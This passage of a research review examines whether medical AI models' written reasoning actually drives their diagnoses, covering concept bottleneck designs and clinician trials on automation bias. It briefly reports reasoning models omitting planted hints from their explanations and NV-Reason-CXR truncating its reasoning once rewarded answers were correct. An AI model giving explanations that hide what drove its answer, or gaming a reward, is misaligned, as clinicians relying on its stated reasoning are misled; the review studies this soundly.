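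In the comparison by Wu, Xie and colleagues, the larger versions of HuatuoGPT-o1 scored lower when asked for steps, even though they had been trained on medical reasoning. Asking for steps lowered the score of Qwen2.5-72B by 2.8 points and that of the HuatuoGPT-o1 model built on it by 2.9. It lowered the score of Llama-3.1-70B by 4.0 points and that of the HuatuoGPT-o1 model built on it by only 1.5, but that model also started from a lower score.

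Some evidence from outside medicine suggests that training models to reason makes them more likely to mention planted hints. Barez and colleagues cite a test in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model. R1 still left them out in 41% of cases, and its training rewarded correct answers and did not use expert reports.

The models from the training experiments would make a better test. Taratynova and colleagues already have two versions of a heart ultrasound model, one trained with reasoning and one without. For chest X-rays, researchers could take a model before and after training on staged chains and have both versions write a chain for the invented patient's film. They would then change "the angles are blunted" to "the angles are sharp", delete everything after the description, and have each version complete the chain.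 If training on reports had taught the model to reason from findings to diagnosis, the trained version should drop the pleural effusions from its answer more often than the untrained one. They would also need to repeat the test with the film hidden, because a model might keep the effusions either because its answer doesn't depend on the chain or because it detected the blunted angles in the film again.

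## Models built so that the answer must follow from the steps

A model that writes its reasoning freely can still use the image when it answers, so its answer may not depend on the written steps. Some developers have changed the model's structure to prevent this. In the strictest designs, the component that produces the answer receives only the steps.

### Taking the image away from the last step

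A concept bottleneck model, a design that dates from 2020, works in two steps. One network, $g$, turns the image $x$ into scores for a fixed list of concepts, such as "enlarged heart". A second network, $f$, turns those scores into the answer without receiving the image:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c}).$$

A user can overwrite a concept score and rerun $f$. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) calls this a concept intervention and says it should help when the concepts are easier to judge than the answer.

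Suppose $f$ computes the probability of oedema from three scores between 0 and 1, with $h$ for an enlarged heart, $a$ for blunted angles and $m$ for increased interstitial markings:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}, \qquad s = -3 + 2h + a + 3m.$$

For the invented patient, $g$ gives 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, so $s$ is 2.1 and the probability of oedema is 0.89. If a radiologist decides that the markings are normal and sets $m$ to 0, the probability falls to 0.43. Correcting a step in a free-form chain isn't guaranteed to change the answer, let alone by a predictable amount.

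The word "PORTABLE" could still bias the answer, because $g$ receives the whole film and might raise $m$ whenever the word appears. But the word can now affect the answer only through a finding that a doctor can check.

*TRACE* (Tarek, Saber and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. Doctors compare two scans under published criteria to judge whether treatment is working. TRACE estimates the tumour's size on each scan, and fixed formulas compute the percentage change and compare it with the criteria's thresholds. For example, growth of at least 40% in volume counts as progression. If TRACE estimates 10 cm³ and then 15 cm³, the growth is 50% and the program flags progression by volume. If a radiologist corrects the second volume to 12 cm³, the growth becomes 20% and the program removes the flag. A small network makes the final choice among four categories,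 from complete response to progression.

In one case, TRACE reported a complete response when the tumour had progressed. Replacing two of its volumes with the reference values changed the answer to progression.

Tarek and colleagues tested the structure by removing parts of it. The F1 score, averaged over the four categories, fell from 0.70 to 0.32 when the model had to learn the percentage changes and thresholds instead of calculating them, and to 0.35 when they replaced the whole structure with a flat list of concepts. These drops probably exaggerate the structure's benefit, because they come from only one of five data splits, the one on which the full model did best. The full model's average over all five was 0.48.

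Predicting the volumes is an odd task for TRACE, because a program could measure them directly from the tumour outlines that TRACE receives as input. A separate program draws these outlines on each scan, and the reference volumes come from them too.

*Structural Bottleneck Reasoning* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, applies a similar idea to questions about medical images. Its framework, StructAlign, uses a predefined list of clinical concepts as hidden variables between the image and the answer. Experts supply the list but don't have to annotate reasoning sentence by sentence. Nguyen and colleagues report improvements of up to 24.64% when the model is trained on only 10% or 40% of the training data. This is evidence that the concepts help the model learn from few examples, but not that correcting a concept would change the answer.

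### Pathology reports assembled from fixed questions

In *Decomposing Whole Slide Image Report Generation with Graph-Constrained Multiple Instance Learning Workflows*, Gitau, Borak and colleagues (2026) divide the writing of a pathology report among classifiers, a graph and a small language model. One classifier identifies the organ on the slide. Separate classifiers answer fixed questions about that organ, such as whether there is a tumour and what grade it is. A graph for the organ determines which question comes next, based on the last answer. The language model then turns the completed questions and answers into a report, without receiving the slide.

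The graphs come from a public collection of 11,220 slides that already have annotated reasoning chains. Gitau and colleagues held out 2,028 slides for testing and scored each chain by comparing its question-answer pairs $\hat{P}$ with the annotated pairs $P$:

$$J = \frac{|P \cap \hat{P}|}{|P \cup \hat{P}|}.$$

If both chains have ten pairs and agree on eight, the score is 8/12, or 0.67. These are the average scores for the full system and six altered versions:

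| Version | Chain score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 0.702 |
| Next question ignores the previous answer | 0.572 |
| Correct organ, most common answer to every question | 0.485 |
| Classifiers' answers without a graph | 0.420 |
| One graph for all seven organs | 0.398 |
| Language model assembles the chain freely | 0.371 |
| Graph with its branches shuffled | 0.320 |

The graph clearly helps, but the score partly measures whether a system's questions match the annotators'. The language model that assembled chains freely never received the graph's list of questions, so it was bound to lose points. The version that always gave the most common answer didn't use the slide once it had the organ, yet it still beat the classifiers without a graph. The fairest comparison is with the version that didn't use the previous answer, since it had the same questions and classifiers. Compared with that version,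 letting each answer determine the next question added 0.13 to the score.

The language model's reports also became more similar to the pathologist's. On a 0-to-1 similarity measure, they scored 0.330 when the model received the answers as an unordered list, 0.495 with the assembled chain, and 0.658 with the annotated chain.

The report depends on the chain of answers, but the answers depend very little on one another. The classifiers, including those that predict the diagnosis, each work from the slide and don't receive the earlier answers. If a pathologist corrected an earlier finding, the system might move to a different question, but whenever it reached the same diagnostic question, it would give the same answer as before. The pathologist can correct the diagnosis and get a corrected report, but correcting a finding doesn't recalculate the diagnosis the way it would in a concept bottleneck.

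### Tracing an error to a stage

If the report on a prostate slide gives the wrong grade, a pathologist or engineer can trace the error by comparing the report with the chain. If the chain has the right grade, the language model worded the report wrongly. If the chain has the wrong grade, the classifier for that question made the error. If the chain is missing the question, an earlier answer led to the wrong branch, or the system chose the wrong organ at the start. A model that goes directly from slide to report has no intermediate answers to check.

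Gitau and colleagues used the same logic to find where their system is weak. The classifiers correctly answered 94% of questions about the presence or extent of something, but 69% of questions about grading and quantities. Questions about grading and quantities made up 14% of all questions and 38% of the errors. A pathologist with little time would benefit from checking the grade first.

Gitau and colleagues also ran the system on 350 slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public American collection that they hadn't used for training. It identified the organ correctly for 64% of these slides, compared with 98.7% of the original test slides. For bladder slides, it was correct only 22% of the time. Its diagnosis matched the recorded one in 61.8% of cases, which rose to 92.6% when they supplied the correct organ.

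Pathologists normally know which organ a specimen came from, so this error is easy to fix. But the 92.6% is less impressive than it looks, because the recorded diagnoses are coarse and the slides for each organ came from a single cancer project. Knowing the organ may therefore be almost enough to give the diagnosis.

Readers can't detect some errors from the chain alone. The system samples at most 128 small tiles from each slide, and Gitau and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss sparse areas of disease. If the tiles don't include a small tumour, the chain will look like that of a healthy patient.

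Long chains also give errors more chances to occur. Gitau and colleagues calculate that a path with 16 transitions is entirely correct 61% of the time if each transition is 97% accurate, but only 22% of the time if each is 91% accurate. *ReCAP* (2026) addresses this problem in concept models by selecting concepts one at a time and trying to reach a confident diagnosis with few of them, which would also leave the clinician less to review.

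### Designs with a looser link

In *A Chain of Diagnosis Framework for Accurate and Explainable Radiology Report Generation*, Jin, Che and colleagues (2025) have a model generate questions and answers about a chest X-ray before it writes the report. The questions cover whether a disease is present, where it is, how severe it is and what caused it. The system links each sentence of the report to the matching answer, and draws boxes on the X-ray for answers about location. A radiologist who finds a wrong answer can correct it, and Jin and colleagues say the system will update the report.

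Adding the questions and answers raised the F1 score for diseases from 0.370 to 0.479 on the MIMIC-CXR collection. Accuracy in naming the affected side rose from 44% to 51%. The reports' wording did not become more similar to the radiologists', so the improvement was in clinical content.

But the component that writes the report receives the image as well as the answers, so it can contradict them. In one example, the model answered that a pleural effusion affected both lungs, but the report correctly placed it only on the left. Jin and colleagues describe this as tolerance of errors. A radiologist's correction to an answer could also fail to change the report, and the paper doesn't say how often that happens.

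A separate module links sentences to answers by comparing the two texts, so a link shows that a sentence and an answer are about the same thing, but not that one led to the other. Given 16 candidates, the module ranked a correct match first 60% of the time.

Zang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *A Medical Multimodal Diagnostic Framework Integrating Vision-Language Models and Logic Tree Reasoning*, try to make the reasoning itself testable. A program breaks the model's chain into groups of three statements: a general rule, a fact about the patient and a conclusion. For the invented patient, these might be "blunted costophrenic angles mean pleural fluid", "this patient's angles are blunted" and "this patient has pleural fluid". Another program gives each group a score $f_k$ of 1 if the conclusion follows, 0.5 if the inference is weak, and 0 if it contradicts the premises or has nothing to do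 with them. Training then penalises the average shortfall over $K$ groups:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{logic}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(1 - f_k).$$

Without this penalty, accuracy on a set of difficult medical questions fell from 77.1% to 72.3%. The similarity between the model's explanations and the reference ones also fell, from 41.6 to 35.7 on a 100-point scale. Zang and colleagues found that too heavy a penalty made the model satisfy the rules but answer less accurately, so they chose a moderate one.

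A valid argument can have false premises, so the three statements about pleural fluid still score 1 even if the patient's angles are actually sharp. A doctor who reads the statements at least knows which fact to check on the film.

Diagnosis poses a more awkward problem because it usually involves reasoning from effects back to causes. "Oedema increases the markings, and the markings are increased, so the patient has oedema" is a reasonable guess but not a valid deduction, since infection also increases them. A model could get full marks by changing the rule to "increased markings mean oedema", which would make the argument valid but the rule less medically accurate. The penalty may therefore encourage overconfident rules, though Zang and colleagues don't test for this.

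The program also builds its tree from a chain the model has already written. The tree can show that a conclusion doesn't follow from its premises, but it can't show that the model used those premises to reach its diagnosis.

### Missing concepts and hidden information

A strict bottleneck model can use only the findings on its list. If the list for chest X-rays has no entry for scarring, the model can't weigh scarring against oedema, and a doctor who sees a scar has nowhere to record it.

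TRACE shows that a sensible list of concepts can leave out a lot. Tarek and colleagues applied the published thresholds directly to the reference measurements, with no learned network. The rules missed 41% of the progressing tumours and all 26 complete responses. The researchers suggest that the experts who assigned the categories also considered factors such as steroid treatment and the patient's general condition, which aren't on the list.

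Developers often compensate for an incomplete list of concepts by letting extra information reach the answer, which researchers call leakage. Some add a second pathway from the image to the answer. Leakage can also happen without one, because a score of 0.83 can carry more information than "yes", and $f$ may learn to use the difference. TRACE passes its final network both the derived figures and a longer internal description of each measurement, and Tarek and colleagues concede that this description may carry extra information. When information leaks, a doctor who reads the concepts can't see everything the answer is based on.

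Forcing each concept to be a plain yes or no reduces leakage but lowers accuracy. On non-medical images, *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) found that such models started out much less accurate than the paper's own, less strict models and improved slowly when users corrected only a few concepts. TRACE also lost some accuracy, with an average F1 of 0.48 against 0.50 to 0.62 for three published models that go directly from the scans to a category, though differences in method make this a rough comparison.

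### When a correct correction makes the answer worse

In simulations, correcting a model's concepts often improves its answers, as it should. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) replaced every wrong concept with the right one in a model for cancer imaging. The AUC rose by 0.011 for masses, 0.034 for calcifications and 0.139 for lung nodules. But a busy doctor would have to find the wrong concepts first, and might correct only one or two.

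Correcting a single step can make a correct answer wrong. Consider a patient with an enlarged heart, clear lungs and no oedema, and the same formula as before. The model misses the enlarged heart ($h = 0$) and wrongly reports increased markings ($m = 0.8$), with $a = 0$. The two errors partly cancel, and the probability of oedema is 0.35, so the answer is correctly "no". A doctor notices the enlarged heart and correctly sets $h$ to 1, but this raises the probability to 0.80 and makes the answer wrong. The probability falls to 0.27 only when the doctor also sets $m$ to 0.

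When Tarek and colleagues corrected TRACE's concepts in random order, its performance fell below its starting level after more than two corrections. Correcting the most influential concepts first steadily improved performance, but they identified those concepts using the correct answers, which a doctor wouldn't have.

*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proves that correcting concepts can do arbitrarily large harm in models with leakage, even when they nearly meet two conditions earlier work proposed as safeguards. The proof uses specially constructed cases, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. The researchers also proposed a training penalty for any increase in error as a user corrects concepts one by one, and found that it greatly reduced the harm.

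Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, argue that low harm can be a bad sign. They split the effect of corrections into two parts:

$$\text{error after} = \text{error before} + \text{harm} - \text{gain}.$$

When a model barely responds to corrections, they do little harm but also bring little gain. Lai and colleagues tested this on three collections of breast ultrasound images, using six concepts, such as a lesion's margin and orientation, from the standard vocabulary for describing breast lesions. They compared a model trained to limit the worst result of a correction with one trained for the average result. Both models had the same starting predictions. In all 21 comparisons, correcting the first model did less harm but lost even more of the gain.

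They also tried the penalty from Verghese and colleagues on the bird photographs for which it was developed. For all 80 lists of concepts, it reduced the harm from corrections but increased the overall error, almost entirely because the predictions were worse before anyone corrected them. A hospital choosing a correctable model should therefore check how accurate the model is after typical corrections, as well as how often corrections make it worse.

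### Trials with clinicians and other users

Gitau, Jin, Tarek and their colleagues tested their systems on stored images, without clinicians using them. Two experts read output from Zang and colleagues' model. They found its explanations more coherent than those of other models, and the reasoning helped them identify wrong inferences, but the paper gives no figures for this.

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested a plain concept bottleneck model with 12 doctors who had expertise in dermatology. They asked each doctor to diagnose ten photographs, each showing either melanoma or a harmless growth. The model displayed its diagnosis and its scores for 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and the doctors could change each score with a slider. The model's diagnosis was right for seven of the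 ten photographs.

Seven of the doctors used the sliders, making 93 changes, 14 of which changed the model's diagnosis. The changes generally made the concept scores more accurate but mostly didn't improve the model's diagnoses. Furby and colleagues conclude that the model and the doctors gave the concepts different weights. Doctors who used the sliders were right 78.6% of the time, and the others 78.0%. No doctor worked without the model, so the trial can't show whether the model helped.

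The doctors agreed with the model's original diagnosis on 82% of the photographs where they left the sliders alone, and on 66% of those where they used them. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that doctors who don't interact with the concepts trust the model too much. But the doctors could equally have used the sliders when they already disagreed with the model.

In a much larger study, *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) had 705 members of the public either identify fraudulent emails or tell two species of sparrow apart. About a third of those who could edit the concepts never did so. In the sparrow task, participants changed only 33% of the wrong concepts, but they were fairly discerning, since they changed just 5% of the right ones. They identified the species correctly 88% of the time when they edited a concept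 and 79% when they didn't. In the email task, editing made no significant difference to accuracy.

Bogani and colleagues attribute the contrast partly to the concepts, because a striped chest is visible in a photograph, while "time pressure" in an email is a matter of judgement. People were also less familiar with sparrows than with emails, so the study can't separate the two explanations. If the type of concept explains the contrast, a doctor would benefit more from being able to edit "blunted costophrenic angles" than "increased interstitial markings", even though the markings are more informative about oedema.

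## Studies of clinicians who read the model's reasoning

Most medical models that reason give doctors a few paragraphs to read, rather than scores to correct as a concept bottleneck does. The most direct evidence on whether those paragraphs help comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial of 101 American radiologists with an average of 14 years of medical experience.

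### An answer, a list or a chain

Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases from a public quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Every case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis. One group worked without AI. The other three groups each saw a different kind of GPT-4 output: a single diagnosis, sometimes with a brief rationale; a ranked list of five possible diagnoses; or a chain of reasoning that ended in a diagnosis. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in the output.

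| Group | Radiologists | GPT-4's own accuracy (%) | Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24 | – | – |
| Answer alone | 24 | 75 | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Ranked list | 30 | 65 for the first diagnosis, 80 for any of the five | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Chain | 23 | 80 | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |

The chain group also scored 7.2 points higher than the answer-alone group (interval 0.3 to 14.2) and 9.7 points higher than the ranked-list group (3.2 to 16.3). The chain's advantage over an answer alone could therefore be large or close to zero.

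### Catching errors or accepting right answers

Spitzer and colleagues think the chain worked because it let radiologists judge the reasoning, and so follow good advice and override bad advice. Their figures only partly support this. The next table shows how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched GPT-4's, in percent. For the ranked list, it counts only GPT-4's first choice.

| GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation | Answer alone | Ranked list | Chain |
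|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 90.1 | 87.7 | 90.8 |
| Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | 81.2 | 75.0 | 94.0 |
| Diagnosis wrong, explanation right | 25.0 | 63.3 | no such cases |
| Both wrong | 30.6 | 80.0 | 30.4 |

When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who read its chain of reasoning repeated the error about as often as those who saw only the answer. The chain seems to help radiologists catch errors only when compared with the ranked list of diagnoses, whose readers very often gave GPT-4's wrong first choice.

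The chain group also had a head start, because GPT-4 was right in 16 cases when it wrote a chain and in 15 when it gave only an answer. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Let $p$ be the share of cases that GPT-4 got right, $a$ the share of those right answers that the radiologists accepted, and $w$ the share of the remaining cases that they got right in spite of wrong advice. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = p\,a + (1-p)\,w.$$

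The percentages in the table imply that $a$ was 0.924 with the chain and 0.889 with the answer alone. The first term is 0.80 × 0.924 = 0.739 for the chain and 0.75 × 0.889 = 0.667 for the answer alone. This difference of 7.2 points accounts for practically all of the chain's advantage, because the cases that GPT-4 got wrong added almost nothing. About four of the points come from GPT-4's extra right answer, and about three come from radiologists accepting right answers more readily.

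Accepting right answers more readily is a benefit, but it is different from detecting errors. The chains also seem to have persuaded the radiologists whether or not the reasoning was sound. The percentages are consistent with eight of the 16 right answers having correct explanations and eight having faulty ones, and the radiologists accepted slightly more of the answers with faulty explanations. They may have missed the faults, or noticed them and correctly judged that the diagnosis was right anyway.

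Overriding a wrong answer does not always correct it. Spitzer and colleagues report that GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists, so on these 20 cases a radiologist who copied its answers would have scored higher than the average one who tried to check them. The chain group overrode GPT-4 in about 70% of the readings where it was wrong and rejected about 8% of its right answers. Because the group scored below GPT-4's 80%, its members can have been right in at most about 30% of the readings where GPT-4 was wrong. In at least about 40% of those readings, they must have replaced one wrong diagnosis with another.

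Strict marking may explain some of this. For example, the researchers marked "metabolic toxicity" wrong when the full answer was manganese poisoning. The main findings were similar when they accepted partly correct answers.

### How well the result holds up

Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove the head start in two ways. They first adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in each case. After this adjustment, the odds of a correct diagnosis were still about 1.7 times as high with the chain as with the answer alone (interval 1.1 to 2.5). This is the best evidence that the chain itself helped, though the adjustment may favor the chain too much. The percentages above imply that 12 of the 20 chains had a faulty explanation, compared with five of the short answers, so the adjustment may increase the chain's estimated benefit to compensate for its worse explanations.

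They then kept only the cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. Radiologists scored 94.0% on these with a chain, 95.8% with the ranked list, 89.6% with the answer alone and 77.6% without AI, and the chain no longer had a significant effect. The percentages imply that only eight cases were left, and these were fairly easy. Spitzer and colleagues point out that this filter removes the cases where AI support made the most difference. The test doesn't support a modest benefit from the chain, but it is too weak to rule one out.

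Adjusting for the radiologists' backgrounds raised the chain's advantage over no AI to 15.1 points. The paper reports that the chain's advantage over the answer alone was 7.0 points, which is not statistically significant (interval −0.9 to 14.9). But the preceding sentence in the paper gives the same figures for the control group, so they may belong to a different comparison.

Adjusting further for decision time and text length cut the chain's advantage to 4.6 points over no AI and 2.5 over the answer alone. These smaller figures are hard to interpret because the chains averaged 189 words and the short answers 63, so length and format are almost the same variable. Also, if a chain helps by making people look at the images for longer, adjusting for time hides part of the benefit.

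The poor result for the ranked list is surprising, because a doctor checking a diagnosis needs to compare it with the alternatives. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the five diagnoses looked like a complete set, which discouraged radiologists from thinking of others. But the list gave only a short justification for each diagnosis. A chain that weighed the same findings for and against each alternative might have a different effect, but this trial didn't test one.

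The researchers did not record whether the radiologists read the steps, so some may have skipped to the diagnosis at the end. The trial also provides little evidence about training on expert reports, because GPT-4 wrote these chains in response to a prompt. The version used in the trial dates from early 2024.

### Two models trained on radiologists' reasoning

Two models from the chip company Nvidia are closer to the kind of training this report examines, since they learned from both dictated reasoning and rewritten reports. The first, NV-Reason-CXR, reads chest X-rays. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (Myronenko, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how radiologists talked through 100 films in a recommended order, from image quality to a final summary. Using these as examples, a language model then rewrote about 100,000 hospital reports in the same style, expanding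 each from a paragraph or two to a page or two.

The rewriting added findings that the radiologists had not written. In one report, the radiologist mentioned a chest tube, a small pneumothorax, an effusion with some opacity, an enlarged heart and a clear left side. The rewritten version added that the windpipe was open, the ribs and collarbones were normal, and there was no free air under the diaphragm.

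After fine-tuning the model on these texts, the developers used reinforcement learning to reward it for listing the right abnormalities in the right format. The reward didn't depend on the reasoning steps. The model soon began cutting its reasoning short once the list was correct, leaving out the normal findings, so the developers penalised outputs of fewer than 400 tokens. Evidently the model could produce a correct list without much of the reasoning, and the penalty kept the extra reasoning in for the reader's benefit.

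Two radiologists tested the model on ten films, eight of them abnormal. They read each film three times, always first writing a report without AI, then seeing only a list of predicted abnormalities, and finally seeing the full reasoning and a structured report they could copy and edit. Abnormal films took about 5.5 minutes without AI and 2.5 minutes with the full output. Normal films took about the same time either way, because hospital software already supplies a template for them.

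By the third reading, however, the radiologists knew the film well, and a finished draft report saves dictation even if the reasoning doesn't help. They said the bare list saved little time because they still had to find and describe each abnormality. But that list came without a draft, so the comparison can't separate the value of the reasoning from the value of the draft.

In *NV-Reason-CT*, Myronenko, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to CT scans of the chest and abdomen. They trained the model on about 550,000 examples, again combining a limited number of dictated readings with reports rewritten in the same style. Two radiologists read ten cases, first without AI and then with it, and their average time fell from 26.25 minutes to 13.13. The researchers acknowledge that the radiologists' memory of the cases may have contributed to the reduction. A fair estimate would need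 radiologists who see each scan only once, some with the model's output and some without.

Both studies relied on questionnaires to judge how the model affected decisions. In the CT study, the radiologists gave an average of 4.70 out of 5 to the statement that the output had made them more confident, and 4.95 to the statement that it had not biased them towards wrong conclusions. A radiologist who had accepted a false finding would probably give the same ratings, because they wouldn't know they had been misled. Neither study reports how accurate the radiologists were with or without the model. Myronenko and colleagues describe the CT results as preliminary perceptions and say that accuracy and safety need separate evaluation.

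The ratings are also a little odd, because the radiologists tended to disagree that the CT model had found anything they had missed (2.60) but agreed that its suggestions had improved their final decision (4.70). It isn't clear what improved, unless they meant the wording of the report.

Ten cases are too few to show what happens when such a model misses something serious. On a larger set of scans, NV-Reason-CT's F1 score was 0.92 for pleural effusion but 0.28 for pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lungs. A radiologist who spends half the usual time on a scan may also miss a clot that the model missed.

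An anecdote from the X-ray study shows how stated reasons can expose a mistake. NV-Reason-CXR reported a pneumothorax that wasn't there, and when someone asked for its evidence, it cited a chest drain. Doctors use drains to treat pneumothorax, so the two often appear together, but a drain isn't evidence that air is still present. A radiologist could dismiss the finding immediately. But the model gave this reason in answer to a follow-up question, which a busy reader might never have asked.

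### Advice that is wrong on purpose

A better way to measure error detection is to plant errors and count how many doctors accept them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

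Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for doctors who received the error-free recommendations. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7). This gap is an average over all six cases, so if the errors didn't affect scores on the three cases without them, the loss on the three cases with errors was about 28 points.

According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants consulted the AI. This is the closest any of the trials comes to recording whether doctors looked at the advice, though a doctor who opens a recommendation may still skip the reasoning. If the remaining 30% never saw the planted errors, the effect on those who did was larger than the average across all participants.

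Experience gives some protection against wrong AI advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Each suggestion was a category on the standard scale for mammograms, so these figures are a rough baseline for how experts respond to a wrong answer without reasoning. The review cautions that the system was simulated and that the numbers don't carry over directly to practice.

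It is uncertain whether an explanation would have made the fall smaller. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another review, concludes that visual or written explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. It also describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals, in which incorrect AI advice lowered accuracy below the level people reached unaided.

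Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. All of them had the usual reference sources, and half of the doctors could also use a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, and the time per case was similar. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who didn't have it. The doctors who had the model could ask it to explain anything it wrote, so being able to read its reasons was evidently not enough to make them as accurate as the model. They may not have known what to ask, or may have trusted their own first impression.

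These trials establish that wrong advice does harm, but none compared clinicians who got wrong advice with a chain to clinicians who got the same advice without one. Spitzer and colleagues came closest, but their chain group saw only four wrong diagnoses. Such a trial would be fairly simple. Researchers would keep GPT-4's diagnosis for each case the same, whether right or wrong, and vary only whether the radiologist sees the steps. They could also log how long the steps stay on the screen.

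### Staged text and plain text

There also seems to be no trial that compares a staged chain with a free-form one among clinicians. The closest comparison comes from outside medicine. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, recruited 50 people through university classes and showed them GPT-5's solutions to arithmetic, logic and general-knowledge problems in six formats. Some of the solutions contained a single planted error. These are the results for four of the formats, in percent:

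| Format | Chose it as their favourite | Saw an error in a correct solution | Located the planted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chain | 22.0 | 7.7 | 95.5 |
| Plan, then solution | 26.0 | 19.2 | 57.1 |
| Series of smaller problems | 22.0 | 20.8 | 90.5 |
| General template, then solution | 14.0 | 17.4 | 52.2 |

More participants preferred a plan followed by a solution, but they were much better at finding errors in a plain chain of reasoning. The difference in false alarms is less convincing evidence, because each participant judged only one solution per format, so the gap between 7.7% and 20.8% probably amounts to about three people.

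A planned solution may be harder to check because the same point can appear twice, once in the plan and once when the model carries it out. A reader might then mark a different step from the one the researchers altered. Staged medical chains also repeat some points in this way. If the model wrongly describes the heart as enlarged, the mistake can appear again under the diagnosis.

The formats that Lim and colleagues tested are not clinical stages, however. A radiologist already knows the order in which to examine a chest, so stages that follow this order could help a radiologist check a chain of reasoning more than they would help a student facing an unfamiliar puzzle. The differences between formats may also come partly from wording and length, as the researchers acknowledge. Still, the result is a reason not to treat doctors' preference for a format as evidence that it works.

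In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), a study of general readers, participants found long chains of reasoning overwhelming and struggled to connect premises to conclusions when the model corrected itself or branched off. DiagCoT's reasoning, which includes "hmm" and "wait", may be hard to check for the same reason. Some participants started from the plan and others from the key assumptions, and several checked steps by searching the web or using their own knowledge.

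*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) showed readers flawed reasoning and found that those who agreed with the model and trusted it more detected fewer errors. Their trust seemed to depend on whether they agreed with the model's answer. Omitted steps were particularly hard to notice, perhaps because readers fill in a missing premise themselves. A radiologist could easily do this when the reasoning goes straight from an enlarged heart to pulmonary oedema, since every radiologist knows the missing step.

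### Checking in everyday practice

Very little evidence comes from routine care. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of language models have used fixed written cases or structured tasks. A written case gives the doctor all the relevant facts at once, with no other patients waiting. The paper's own consultations took place in real time but were also simulated.

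One exception is *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial of a chatbot called PreA in real consultations. The researchers found that a classifier did little better than chance at distinguishing notes by doctors who had PreA's help from notes by doctors who didn't. They regard this as compelling evidence that doctors weren't simply adopting the chatbot's assessments. But the notes would also look alike if the doctors had ignored the assessments, or if the chatbot usually wrote what they would have written anyway, so the comparison doesn't show whether anyone checked the chatbot's reasoning.

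Interviews give some idea of how doctors check AI output outside experiments. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 doctors training as general practitioners in Germany, 15 of whom used AI at least several times a week. Most used ChatGPT or the AI built into Amboss, a medical reference service, often to get ideas for possible diagnoses. Twelve had come across invented or contradictory information.

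Twelve of the trainees checked answers against guidelines or reference works they trusted, and nine relied on their own medical knowledge. Six opened the sources that the AI cited, and six questioned the AI further. Four said they discarded an answer if a contradiction remained. Dreher and colleagues list no strategy of going through the model's reasoning step by step. The interviews covered AI use in general, so some trainees may do this without having mentioned it.

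The trainees' favourite method, checking against an outside source, works whether or not the model shows its reasoning. They can check a drug's dose against a guideline even if the model gives no reason for it. For an X-ray, a reference work can confirm that blunted angles suggest fluid, but confirming that this patient's angles are blunted requires looking at the film. Radiologists therefore have more use for a well-grounded chain of reasoning than these trainees do, but less chance of checking it against an outside source.

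The trainees also recognised that checking depends on what they already know. One said that to notice a mistake, "I have to have a certain amount of knowledge". Several thought general practitioners were especially easy to influence because they often have no colleague to ask.

Nine trainees used AI to confirm a judgement they had already made, and nine described a false sense of security. A doctor who suspects oedema and reads fluent reasoning that reaches the same conclusion will feel more certain, even if both have overlooked the same sign of infection. The doctor is then least likely to check the steps in the cases where nobody else will catch the mistake.
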